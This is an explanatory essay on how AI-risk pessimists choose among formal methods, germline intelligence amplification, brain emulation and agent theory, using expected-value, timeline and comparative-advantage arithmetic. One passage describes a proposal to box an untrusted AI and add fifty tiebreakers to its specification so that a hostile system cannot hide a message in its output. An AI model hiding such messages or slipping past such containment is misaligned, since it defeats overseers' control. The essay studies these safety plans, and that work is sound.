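# How pessimists about AI alignment choose among long-shot bets: expected value, expertise and bias

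## The four long-shot bets and who backs them

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders and users intend. Most work on mainstream alignment. They try to ensure that the kinds of trained system companies already build are safe, using training, testing, oversight and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). Pessimists are a minority who expect these methods to fail on AI systems much more capable than people. Many of them think such a failure could end in human extinction.

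Pessimists about AI alignment share a forecast but back different plans. Some write mathematical specifications for software and power grids, while others want parents to be able to choose genomes for much cleverer children. Others try to copy a brain into a computer, or prove theorems about what it means for something to have a goal. The daily work in these fields has little in common, and a specialist in one could not easily judge a paper in another. Why pessimists have chosen such different plans is open to dispute.

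Each of the four programmes is a long-shot bet, meaning a research programme that its own backers think will probably fail and that they pursue because success would matter greatly. The usual defence of such a bet runs through expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's worth times its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Pessimists mostly value a bet by how much it would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a hypothetical programme has a 2% chance of success, and success would cut that probability by 30 percentage points. Its expected value is a reduction of 0.6 points. A second programme with a 50% chance of cutting the probability by one point has an expected value of 0.5 points. The long shot is therefore slightly better in expectation, even though it has a 98% chance of failing.

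No one person supplies a whole programme, so someone choosing what to work on needs to estimate the value of their own contribution. A bet's general value is what one more unit of typical effort or money achieves. Personal fit is what a given person achieves on that bet divided by what a typical worker on it achieves. Multiplying the two gives the value of that person's effort on the bet. A neuroscientist with a personal fit of 5 on brain emulation and 1 on formal methods would achieve as much on either if formal methods had five times the general value.

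### Formal methods

Formal methods are techniques for stating mathematically what a system may do and then proving, or checking by machine, that it complies. David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as davidad, proposed in 2022 using such proofs to constrain powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, names three parts that any scheme of this kind needs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

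In Dalrymple's own version, the AI stays untrusted throughout. In a July 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compared it to uranium, which engineers seal in a containment vessel and draw useful work from. People write a problem in the language of the world model, such as designing a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. The boxed AI returns a design with a proof, and the design leaves the box only after a trusted program has checked the proof. A hostile system might still engrave a hidden message on the mask. To prevent this, the specification includes a ranked list of perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature, so that only one answer can be the best and the AI has no freedom left to abuse. Dalrymple guesses that tasks that could be specified this tightly generate 5 to 12% of GDP.

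The world model here could support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once stays below 1%, but it is not a simulator, and nobody could use it to forecast the weather fifteen years out. The proof might be too complex for any person to follow, but thousands of scientists could together audit its assumptions, which would be drawn from established science.

The method makes the world safer only if every actor with enough computing power to be dangerous adopts it or an equivalent. Dalrymple now regards this as the step where the plan fails. He still thinks the engineering is feasible, but in 2022 he allowed five to ten years for it, and he now says the tools would already have to be ready. He has also given up on an agreed slowdown, partly because China has begun a crash effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chipmaking machines.

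ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, is the main funder of the work. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. In November 2025 the agency cancelled a planned £18m machine-learning effort. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the needed skills by default. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), he had handed the programme to Nora Ammann by the end of April 2026 and stayed on as an adviser. Ammann had helped shape the programme from the start.

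The programme's original thesis aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on this less likely than before and redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Engineers have already used formal methods for this in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. They built verified components that withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The work needed for such proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and Ammann is betting that AI can now do that work.

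ARIA has put £22m into eight projects since the revision of May 2026, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The teams use AI to try to prove that software and hardware built for real use are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A standing call offers further teams £2.5m to £3.5m each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA has a separate partner attack each system that a team verifies. In July Dalrymple described the ambitious part, world-modelling, as all theory so far, with a treatise of several hundred pages due in September and useful tools expected at the end of 2027.

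Dalrymple no longer counts as a pessimist. In January 2026, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and he now values proofs mainly as a way for trustworthy AI systems to cooperate against rogue ones. Ammann calls the programme a set of bets about a moving target. One of her open questions is whether to assume that frontier models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030", since how much AI can help with proofs depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A pessimist has reason to doubt that models will stay steerable. The formal-methods bet in its present form depends partly on the success of the mainstream alignment work it was meant to replace.

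### Human intelligence amplification

Human intelligence amplification means using biology or technology to make people much better at solving hard problems. Pessimists who back it believe that alignment has a solution but that nobody now alive is likely to find it in time. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, set a goal of having many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean. He estimated that about one person in a trillion reaches that level, so most likely none of the eight billion people alive today do.

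Benson-Tilsen considered many ways to increase human intelligence, including brain implants, transplanted neurons and better tools for thought, and found most of them too weak. Even on an optimistic view, editing genes in adult brains would add at most two or three standard deviations, because the brain is past its learning windows and many of the relevant genes are no longer active. He settled on germline engineering, which means growing a child from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with high intelligence. It is part of reprogenetics, the wider field of technology that lets parents make genomic choices for future children.

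The plan requires knowing which genome to aim for, a problem Benson-Tilsen considers solved well enough. Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, explain a little over 12% of the observed variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or roughly a third. Using selection to raise a genome's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or some 50 points.

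That effect is very large but still less than half of his target. For the same selection to reach seven standard deviations, the score would have to explain about half of the variation in IQ, unless the parents were far above average. Better scores could close the gap in principle, since he attributes more than 70% of the variation to genes.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that making a cell with the chosen genome is probably not that hard. Laboratories might edit stem cells, select whole chromosomes, or put cells through repeated rounds of meiosis (the division that shuffles genes into sperm and eggs) and keep the best each time. But for the embryo to develop healthily, the cell also needs the right epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks that determines which genes are active. Biologists do not fully understand which state is right, and they cannot reliably put a cell into it. Benson-Tilsen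 considers resetting the cell to that state the main bottleneck.

A child conceived in 2030 would turn twenty in about 2050 and would still have to solve the alignment problem. A halt, meaning an enforced stop or long delay in building more powerful AI, would therefore help this bet a great deal, although Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time without one. He also concedes that the baby cannot consent and that this route is the most politically contentious.

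He is more confident about some parts of the plan than others. In 2024 he wrote that germline engineering, as a technique, "is the way that will work", and he called strong amplification the only way forward for humanity. He now promotes the field through the Berkeley Genomics Project, whose December 2025 funding appeal, *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, is more guarded. It answers the question of tractability with "hard to say" and claims only "a quite substantial chance" of having enough time.

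Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), perhaps the best-known pessimists, also favour amplification. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ranks it among "the most hopeful strategies available" but says this doesn't mean it would be easy or guaranteed to work. The page sets a lower bar than Benson-Tilsen does, suggesting that one or two steps beyond Einstein might be enough. It also argues that amplification could make people safer without contributing to alignment research, because cleverer people might design better treaties and institutions, and faster progress in medicine and science would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

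The project is small. By December 2025, donors had covered the minimum it needed to keep going. It leaves embryo selection, embryo editing and making eggs and sperm in the laboratory to the companies and academics already working on them. It looks instead for neglected problems a step beyond these, which academics tend to avoid because they are speculative or controversial. It also tries to build a field. *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley* invited specialists in polygenic prediction, embryo editing and artificial wombs.

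Commercial interest is real but unsteady. In March 2026, the founder of Manhattan Genomics, an embryo-editing startup, closed the company less than a year after its launch and said she was starting another, according to an Endpoints News story that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) circulated.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means running a scanned brain as software, in enough detail that it thinks as the original did. Scientists would map a brain's neurons and their connections, use recordings from living brains to model how the neurons behave, and run the model on a computer connected to a real or simulated body. An emulated researcher could work faster than a living one and run as many copies, and colleagues could inspect every internal state. The idea appeals to pessimists because an emulated mind would start out with human motives, which nobody knows how to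 train into a machine reliably. Emulated people might solve alignment, or at least keep pace with other AI.

Progress has been considerable since Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap in 2008. Neuroscientists can now record from tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about a hundred times more than 25 years ago, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. They have complete wiring diagrams of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and of the adult fruit fly. Recording activity across a whole brain is less advanced than mapping its wiring. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, published that October, found no method that records every spike of more than 90% of the neurons in a brain at the same time, in any organism. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* points out that the wiring diagrams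 trace the outlines of cells but lack labels for the key proteins. Without those labels, a modeller has to guess at much of what a connection does.

Eon Systems, an American startup, has made the boldest claim so far. In March 2026 it presented a model of a fruit-fly brain that runs a simulated body and produces several behaviours (Nemitz 2026, *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*). The model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon plans to model a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years.

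This claim comes from Eon itself, and "emulation" may overstate what the company has achieved. The October 2025 report uses the term only for a model that matches the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Plausible behaviour does not establish that match, and nobody has the whole-brain recordings that would. Scale is also an obstacle, since a mouse brain has 560 times as many neurons as Eon's fly, and a human brain, with 86 billion, has over 1,200 times as many as the mouse.

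Much of the underlying science comes from groups with no stake in the pessimists' argument. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* presents its map as a resource for biology, pharmacy and medicine. The team expects to help map a zebrafish brain and part of a mouse brain next, but says modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

Benson-Tilsen shares the wish for better minds with people working on brain emulation, but he wrote the most pointed case against their method. He argued in 2024 that researchers have some understanding of what happens in a neuron within a second, but hardly any of the processes longer than five seconds that valuable thinking requires. People working on emulation mostly ignore these slower processes because they have enough problems already. An experiment that tested every step from scan to thought would be extremely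 expensive, and it is hard to say what the right result would be when testing a single part.

His other objections concern what could happen if emulation succeeded, even partly. A partly working emulation could be a major advance in AI, and its size would not be limited by a skull. An emulation might also have altered values. Much of what people care about depends on structures beneath the cortex, which vary more in their physiology than the cortex does, so modellers would need far more science to get them right. Where that science was missing, they would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. He wrote that every other route to amplification modifies a normal human brain, while emulation has to build one from scratch.

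Eon's fly does little to answer these objections. It shows that a wiring diagram can drive a body, which is evidence about fast processes but little evidence about slow ones. The objection about partial success should trouble a pessimist most, because it means the bet could raise the risk it is supposed to lower. A supporter of emulation can reply that a half-finished copy of a human brain is still less alien than a trained network, but that reply depends on getting the subcortical structures right.

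### Agent theory

Agent theory, also called agent foundations, is mathematical work on what goals, beliefs and agency are. Its backers argue that nobody can direct a very capable AI system toward a goal without an exact definition of what a goal is for such a system. A finished theory would let engineers identify a trained network's goals, or design a system that keeps a specified goal as its capabilities grow. Someone would still have to turn the theory's definitions and theorems into a working design, and the leading developers would have to use it.

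MIRI did much of the founding work. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are good enough that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money against them while risking a limited sum. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, described the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its surroundings, so it cannot hold a full model of them, and it may have to reason about copies or later versions of itself.

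John Wentworth works on whether an AI system would share people's concepts. Suppose someone flips a bent coin two thousand times. Once you know the coin's bias, the first thousand flips don't help you predict the rest, and either thousand alone is enough to estimate the bias closely. Wentworth and David Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they considered two agents that make the same predictions with different internal variables, and proved that these properties guarantee a translation from one agent's variables to the other's, even when the properties hold only approximately. If human concepts such as "tree" or "person" are natural latents, an AI system that predicts the world well should contain corresponding variables that people can find and refer to. The theorem doesn't establish whether the concepts that matter for safety are natural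 latents.

Vanessa Kosoy wants guarantees of a kind familiar from the theory of machine learning. A regret bound is a ceiling on how much worse an agent does over time than the best policy it could have followed. The usual proofs assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, which cannot hold for an agent smaller than the world around it. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, the agent holds a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy π whose worst case within the set is best:

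max over π of ( min over μ in C of E[U | μ, π] )

Here U is the payoff. The set can leave unconstrained whatever the agent cannot model. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published regret bounds for agents of this type. Such bounds are still far from a safe AI system, because the theorems take the payoff as given, and specifying the payoff is a large part of the alignment problem.

The main doubt among people inside the field is whether the research can succeed in time. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth gave his programme better than even odds of working before dangerous AI arrived, which would mean it was not a long shot. MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, had sponsored the institute's agent foundations team but lost confidence that it could produce significant results soon enough, and MIRI and the team parted ways in 2024.

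## The view that different bets follow from different forecasts

The simplest explanation of why pessimists back different bets is that they hold different beliefs about the future. On this view, they all try to maximise expected value, and a pessimist who came to share another's beliefs would switch to that person's bet. This requires only that their choices respond to their beliefs as if they had calculated the expected values, even if they never did.

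The belief they argue about most is how long it will be until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people. One way to write the value of a bet is as a sum over the years t in which AGI might arrive:

EV = Σ f(t) × s(t)

Here f(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t, and s(t) is how much the bet would reduce the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived that year. For amplification through children, s(t) is close to zero for at least the next twenty years and then rises. For proof tools due at the end of 2027, s(t) could rise sooner, but it stays low unless the main developers adopt them. A halt raises the value of slow bets because it makes AGI more likely to arrive in later years.

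If this view is right, people with the same forecasts should tend to back the same bet, and they should switch bets when their forecasts change.

### What each backer believes

Benson-Tilsen has expected AGI to come late. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), posted as TsviBT, he gave it a 3–10% chance of arriving within ten to fifteen years and a 40–45% chance of arriving in the 45 years or so after that. His median was about 2075, and he stressed that these were guesses. In 2024, as tsvibt, he put the time available at "some decades".

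His more recent claim is weaker. In *New cause area*, a 2026 forum post, he argued only that it makes little sense to be more than 80% confident of AGI within fifteen years. A reader could accept that and still think AGI is more likely than not by 2041.

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI is coming too soon gives his reasons. Current systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and he thinks they are poor at producing good new concepts. He attributes most of their skill to copying what people have already worked out, so he sees rapid gains in skill as weak evidence of how well they can think for themselves. He also doubts that AI will greatly speed up the most important research, because writing code is not the bottleneck. An AI system that regularly came up with important new concepts would be direct evidence against this position.

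Abram Demski, the co-author of *Embedded Agency*, debated him in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski accepted much of this description of AI systems at the time but doubted that their limits would last. AI companies had already changed their training methods twice when the old ones fell short, first to make chatbots and then to make models that reason step by step. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can also keep trying after any number of failures. Demski put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%.

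A late date makes Benson-Tilsen's bet possible but does not explain why he chose it, since several decades would also be plenty of time for agent theory. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) reports that he spent seven years at MIRI working on how to keep AI from destroying humanity and concluded that he was not clever enough to solve the problem. He doesn't think anybody alive is. His belief that able minds are the scarce resource separates him from the theorists.

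He ranks a halt as the top priority, above amplification, but asks what people would do with the extra time. "In the long run, you still need an out," he wrote. He compares a halt to bailing out a leaking boat, which helps only if someone is also mending the hull. If amplification were the only lasting way out, having it a year sooner would be worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think able thinkers are scarce, but they tie amplification more closely to a halt in AI development. Their book calls for an international ban on building superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen reports in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that Yudkowsky proposes amplification as a way out, perhaps the main one, for a world that has already delayed AGI but cannot rely on the delay lasting. On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that smarter people would be "pre-aligned" because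 they would share ordinary human motives and others could judge which of them were kind.

Dalrymple thought the missing thing was a guarantee. He told The Cognitive Revolution that from 2022 to 2025 he counted on international coordination to get his method adopted, as a shared rule about how to proceed rather than a halt. He said the best safety case is not to build the system, and that governments would easily agree to this if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more. Governments do not believe this, and he thinks some would now rather race than have everyone slow down. He thinks a severe enough warning could still change that, but is unlikely to.

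Other people who looked at his plan expected it to take far longer. Dalrymple recalled that when he estimated five to ten years, Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, said 30 to 60. A commenter on *Davidad's bold plan for alignment*, a long post explaining the plan, guessed "closer to 60 years than 6". One of the post's authors later wrote that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than he had thought, and regretted that nobody had built a simple prototype after two years. They disagreed about s(t), the usefulness of the bet at a given date. A 50-year gap there matters at least as much as most disputes about when AGI will come.

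Wentworth's beliefs fit the view less well. In *The Plan*, in 2021, he put his median for AGI at perhaps ten to fifteen years away. But he added that timelines hardly affected his strategy, and that he wouldn't change it much unless the time left fell to about two years. He thinks the main thing missing is a theory, because people are still confused about what agency is.

Backers of whole brain emulation want a mind already known to have human motives. An emulation doesn't have to grow up, so it could help even if it arrived shortly before AGI, whereas amplification has to be ready about twenty years earlier. Backers of emulation therefore need more confidence that neuroscience will move quickly than that AGI will arrive late. Eon's plan to model a mouse brain within two years reflects that confidence. Benson-Tilsen agrees that emulation would work, but he expects it to take longer than reprogenetics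 and thinks it very dangerous.

### Whether amplification arrives too late

The usual objection to amplification is that children take too long to grow up. Benson-Tilsen concedes much of this, writing that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within fifteen years.

Forecasts published in 2026 differ widely on whether there is that much time. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, an AI system that can take over the programming at a leading AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May, and their median year for AGI was 2050, about when a child conceived in 2030 would turn twenty. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. It also depends on a demanding definition, under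 which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The twenty-year gap exists partly because the two groups were forecasting different events. An automated coder might speed up the rest of AI research, but it is not yet AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a date between those of the two groups. He told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. A child conceived in 2030 would be about seven in 2038.

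Someone who held both of the experts' median estimates would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance that the first children would reach adulthood before AGI. Under the AI Futures Project's timeline, the children could probably help only if governments secured a halt lasting well over a decade.

Benson-Tilsen replies that speeding up amplification has value even for people who expect AGI soon. Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year, if it has not arrived already. Half of the probability then falls within the first fourteen years. If amplification made the world safe in 40 years' time instead of 50, it would prevent catastrophe in the cases where AGI would have arrived between those dates:

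0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 0.05

The risk falls by about five percentage points. At 10% a year, half of the probability lies within the first seven years, and the gain is still about one point. Benson-Tilsen's own numbers from 2023 put roughly one percentage point on each year of that period, so the gain from the same decade would be nine or ten points. The value of his bet therefore varies about tenfold with the forecast, but it stays above zero.

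These figures are generous in some ways, because they assume that AGI causes catastrophe if it arrives before the way out exists, that the way out never fails, and that the work brings it forward by a decade. If the work brought it forward by only one year, and the way out had a one-in-five chance of working, the project would be worth about a tenth of a percentage point at the 5% rate.

In another respect, the calculation undervalues slow bets. Many people who expect AGI soon think that present methods will be enough to produce it. If those methods failed, AGI might be a long way off. Suppose someone gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does not, a 2% chance in each year after that. Their chance of AGI within ten years is higher than the 65% in the 10% model, yet the gained decade is worth 1.5 points to them, against one point in that model. The value of a slow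 bet depends on how much probability is left in the distant years, and a median date is a poor guide to that.

Even before any of the children had grown up, amplification might also weaken the case for racing to build AGI, if the public saw cleverer people as a credible way to get many of the same benefits. Benson-Tilsen guesses that this effect is "presumably not very large", since many developers want money, power or status and would find another justification. He is probably right, because the prospect of more brilliant scientists in 2050 would not deter companies from building products they can sell this year.

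He also accepts that some of the cleverer people might work on AGI. He thinks amplification would probably reduce the risk on balance, but says he is not sure.

Amplifying adults would avoid the long wait. Benson-Tilsen says he would work on this if he thought strong amplification was possible in less than a couple of decades, and that he would probably leave reprogenetics for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such an effort, he expects adult methods to be slow as well. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from the billions of people already alive, whereas testing a treatment on an adult brain might take a year to yield a single data point. He has said in advance what change in his forecast would change his bet, as we would expect if the bet follows from the forecast.

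### Backers who share a forecast

People's choices about agent theory do not fit this view well. Demski has worked on it for years and sees an even chance of AGI by 2029, while Benson-Tilsen expects AGI much later and has left alignment research for genetics. If forecasts of when AGI will arrive were all that mattered, one would expect the reverse, because slow theoretical work better suits someone who thinks there are decades left. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with Wentworth about how fast the theory would advance. They gave up on it as too slow, whereas Wentworth, at the time of *The Plan*, thought his version would probably be ready in time.

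People with the same forecast of when AGI will arrive can still disagree about which dates to plan for. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with much of its case for wide uncertainty about AGI but concluded that most people should still focus on an early arrival. The commenter argued that early arrival is riskier and more neglected, and that it is easier to plan for a world that has not changed much yet. Benson-Tilsen favors planning for a later arrival, because he thinks hardly anything would work if AGI is five years away and effort would achieve more if it comes later.

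People who agree on everything can also have good reason to back different bets. Joining a bet usually achieves less as more people work on it. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up amplification. If everyone separately chose the top bet on a shared list, they would overcrowd the fast bets and leave the slow ones empty, even if the forecast behind the list were correct. So when people with the same forecast back different bets, this is weak evidence against the view, because they may have noticed where others were already working.

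### Backers whose forecasts changed

The best evidence for the view comes from formal methods. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations, so he treated the surprise as a trend across four or five models. He told colleagues he would probably choose no winner for the £18m machine-learning award. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop immediately, and they stopped shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple also turned to computer security, partly because he now expected AI to change society sooner and needed results sooner.

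His forecast about coordination changed soon afterwards, when Reuters reported on China's chipmaking effort at the end of 2025. He then left the programme and now works on how to train AI systems to be wise. This is what the view predicts, and the change went against his interests, since it meant saying his 2022 plan was too late.

Ammann reacted differently to much the same news, keeping the method but changing its purpose. A defender of the view can say that she and Dalrymple must differ on some other belief. The obvious candidate is that he expects a large supply of trustworthy AI systems, while she treats it as an open question whether they will stay steerable. This may well explain their choices, but anyone can explain any choice by adding one more belief after the fact. The explanation supports the view only if the belief was on record before the choice, or visibly changed before it,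 as Dalrymple's did.

Benson-Tilsen has kept to his bet while forecasts have changed sharply. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes finishing a piece on why people kept pushing back their AGI forecasts, just as opinion shifted towards earlier dates. One of his examples is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

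Nobody could run a twenty-year project if they changed direction at every such swing, so it is not irrational to ignore most of them. But Benson-Tilsen now argues that amplification should be a top priority even for people with confident short timelines. His belief that nobody alive can solve alignment explains his choice better than his forecast for AGI, which cannot be his main reason if he would recommend the same bet under their forecast.

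### When the bet shapes the forecast

A person's bet may also influence their forecast. Someone who has spent years on reprogenetics has a motive to find late AGI plausible, just as someone building tools meant to be ready in 2027 has a motive to think they will arrive in time.

Demski gives evidence that forecasts can change for reasons other than new facts. He wrote that over the past few years his views had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median forecast for superintelligence was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen or the researcher Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. People tend to talk most with others who work on the same thing, so if conversations have this much influence, a backer's forecast could unintentionally drift towards whatever suits the bet.

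Benson-Tilsen raised a similar suspicion about other people in 2023. Those who expected AGI soon gave a wide variety of reasons, and he considered whether they were rationalising a claim they had some other motive for making. He also worried that many of them were deferring to one another. Both suspicions apply equally to late forecasts, including his. In 2025 he wrote that he had always taken it for granted that more brainpower is good for humanity, and the first reason he listed for thinking that amplification lowers the risk was that Yudkowsky says so. He asked for counterarguments and allowed that he might talk himself out of the work. His 2023 forecast and his recommendation of amplification appeared in the same post, so the order of publication does not show which view he formed first.

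The best answer to this objection is to value the bet using a forecast from someone with no stake in it. Amplification does reasonably well under the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast and keeps some value at 10% a year, so the case for it does not depend on Benson-Tilsen's own dates. Ord similarly warns that broad uncertainty does not justify choosing whichever timeline is most convenient.

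But borrowing a forecast corrects only part of the expected-value calculation. Forecasting groups publish dates for AGI, but not the probability that a child with a chosen genome will grow up to solve alignment, or that a theory of agency will lead to a working design. Backers have to estimate those probabilities themselves, and a preference for their own bet can bias these estimates the most.

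## The view that expertise belongs in the calculation

Two pessimists who agree about when AGI will arrive and how much each bet would help might still reasonably choose different bets, because people usually achieve more in a field they have trained in. Suppose one has spent ten years proving theorems about software and the other has spent ten years recording from neurons. The first might back formal methods and the second brain emulation even if both cared only about reducing the probability of catastrophe, though an onlooker may suspect that they have simply stuck with what they know.

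The expected value of a person's work depends on how good that person is at it, so for pessimists, following expected value and following their own expertise are not entirely separate choices. The harder question is how large an advantage training gives, and whether it makes up for working on a less valuable bet.

### The break-even rule

Let V be a bet's general value and f a person's fit for it, so that V × f is the value of that person's effort. Someone trained in field B who is considering a rival bet A should stay with B when V_B × f_B is greater than V_A × f_A, which is the same as:

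f_B / f_A > V_A / V_B

A neuroscientist who is four times as effective at work on emulation as at work on formal methods has no reason to switch just because formal methods is twice as valuable.

Fit doesn't help if a bet has no value, and it makes a harmful bet worse. If Benson-Tilsen's fears about partly working emulations are right, V may be negative for emulation, in which case a gifted neuroscientist working on it would do more damage than a mediocre one.

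Fit also changes as people learn. Suppose that someone who switches bets works at a third of their former effectiveness for four years and then catches up fully. If AGI is five years away, they will average 47% of their old effectiveness until then, so the new bet must have a little over twice the general value of the old one to justify switching. If AGI is 25 years away, they will average 89%, and an advantage of 12% is enough. When someone expects AGI therefore affects their choice through f as well as V, and people who expect it soon have a stronger reason to stay with their current bet.

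The rule compares one person's options and ignores everyone else's. That is a mistake when posts are scarce. Suppose that formal methods and emulation have the same general value, that each has money for one more researcher, and that two people are available with these levels of fit:

| | Formal methods | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 4 |
| Paul | 1 | 3 |

Anna has an absolute advantage in both fields and would achieve more on emulation than on formal methods. But if she takes the emulation post, Paul has to work on formal methods, and together they achieve 4 + 1 = 5. If Anna takes formal methods instead, they achieve 3 + 3 = 6. Her comparative advantage is in formal methods, because Paul is three times as good at emulation as at formal methods, while Anna is only a third better at it. General value still matters, because if emulation were more than twice as valuable as formal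 methods, Anna should take the emulation post.

*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) applies similar reasoning to whole disciplines. In its model, institutions change their priorities and some scientists have to move to new areas. The efficient arrangement is the one in which the fewest of them must acquire new knowledge. The model treats all scientists in an area as equally able to move, but according to a footnote, moving would in practice become harder as less adaptable scientists had to do it. Recruitment for a growing bet should therefore start with people who can switch easily, even if more brilliant people work in more distant fields.

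A pessimist can seldom do this calculation properly, because it requires knowing who else would take the post. In fields this small, there may well be no one else. Anna's sacrifice makes sense only if Paul exists and would take the emulation job.

### Why noisy estimates favour staying put

The break-even rule uses the true values of V, but people have only estimates of them. When one bet looks far better than another, much of the difference may be estimation error.

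Suppose that the true general values of possible bets vary so that their base-10 logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. A bet one standard deviation above the middle is then ten times as valuable as one in the middle. Suppose also that the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the same scale, which makes it quite ordinary to be wrong by a factor of thirty. If both follow the usual bell curve, the weight that an estimate deserves is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences:

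w = 1² / (1² + 1.5²) = 1 / 3.25 ≈ 0.31

A bet that looks ten times as valuable as another is one unit ahead on the logarithmic scale. The best guess at its true lead is 0.31 units, which makes it only about twice as valuable (10^0.31 ≈ 2). A person who is three times as effective in their own field should therefore stay there.

The result depends heavily on how noisy the estimates are:

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | What an apparent tenfold lead is worth | Apparent lead needed to outweigh a threefold advantage in fit |
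|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 6.3 times | 4 times |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 9 times |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 2.0 times | 36 times |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.6 times | 243 times |

Nobody has measured the noise for these bets, but it is probably large. Changing the AGI forecast alone changes the value of amplification about tenfold, and people disagreed by decades about how long Dalrymple's original plan would take. An error of 0.5 would mean that most estimates fall within a factor of about three of the truth, which is hard to believe for any of the four bets.

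Some errors matter less than this suggests, because they affect both sides of the comparison. Someone who exaggerates the overall risk from AI will overvalue every bet by a similar factor, so the ratios between the bets' estimated values will hardly change. Only errors that favour one bet over another add noise to the comparison.

Estimates of fit are also noisy, so consistency requires shrinking them too. Suppose that people's true advantages in their own field have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, centred on no advantage, and that people judge their own with an error of 0.2. An apparent threefold advantage then shrinks to about 2.1, barely enough to beat the shrunken twofold lead. The argument for staying in one's field is weak for a graduate student who merely feels suited to mathematics, and stronger for people with good evidence of their fit, such as a record of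 results in one field and a failed attempt in another.

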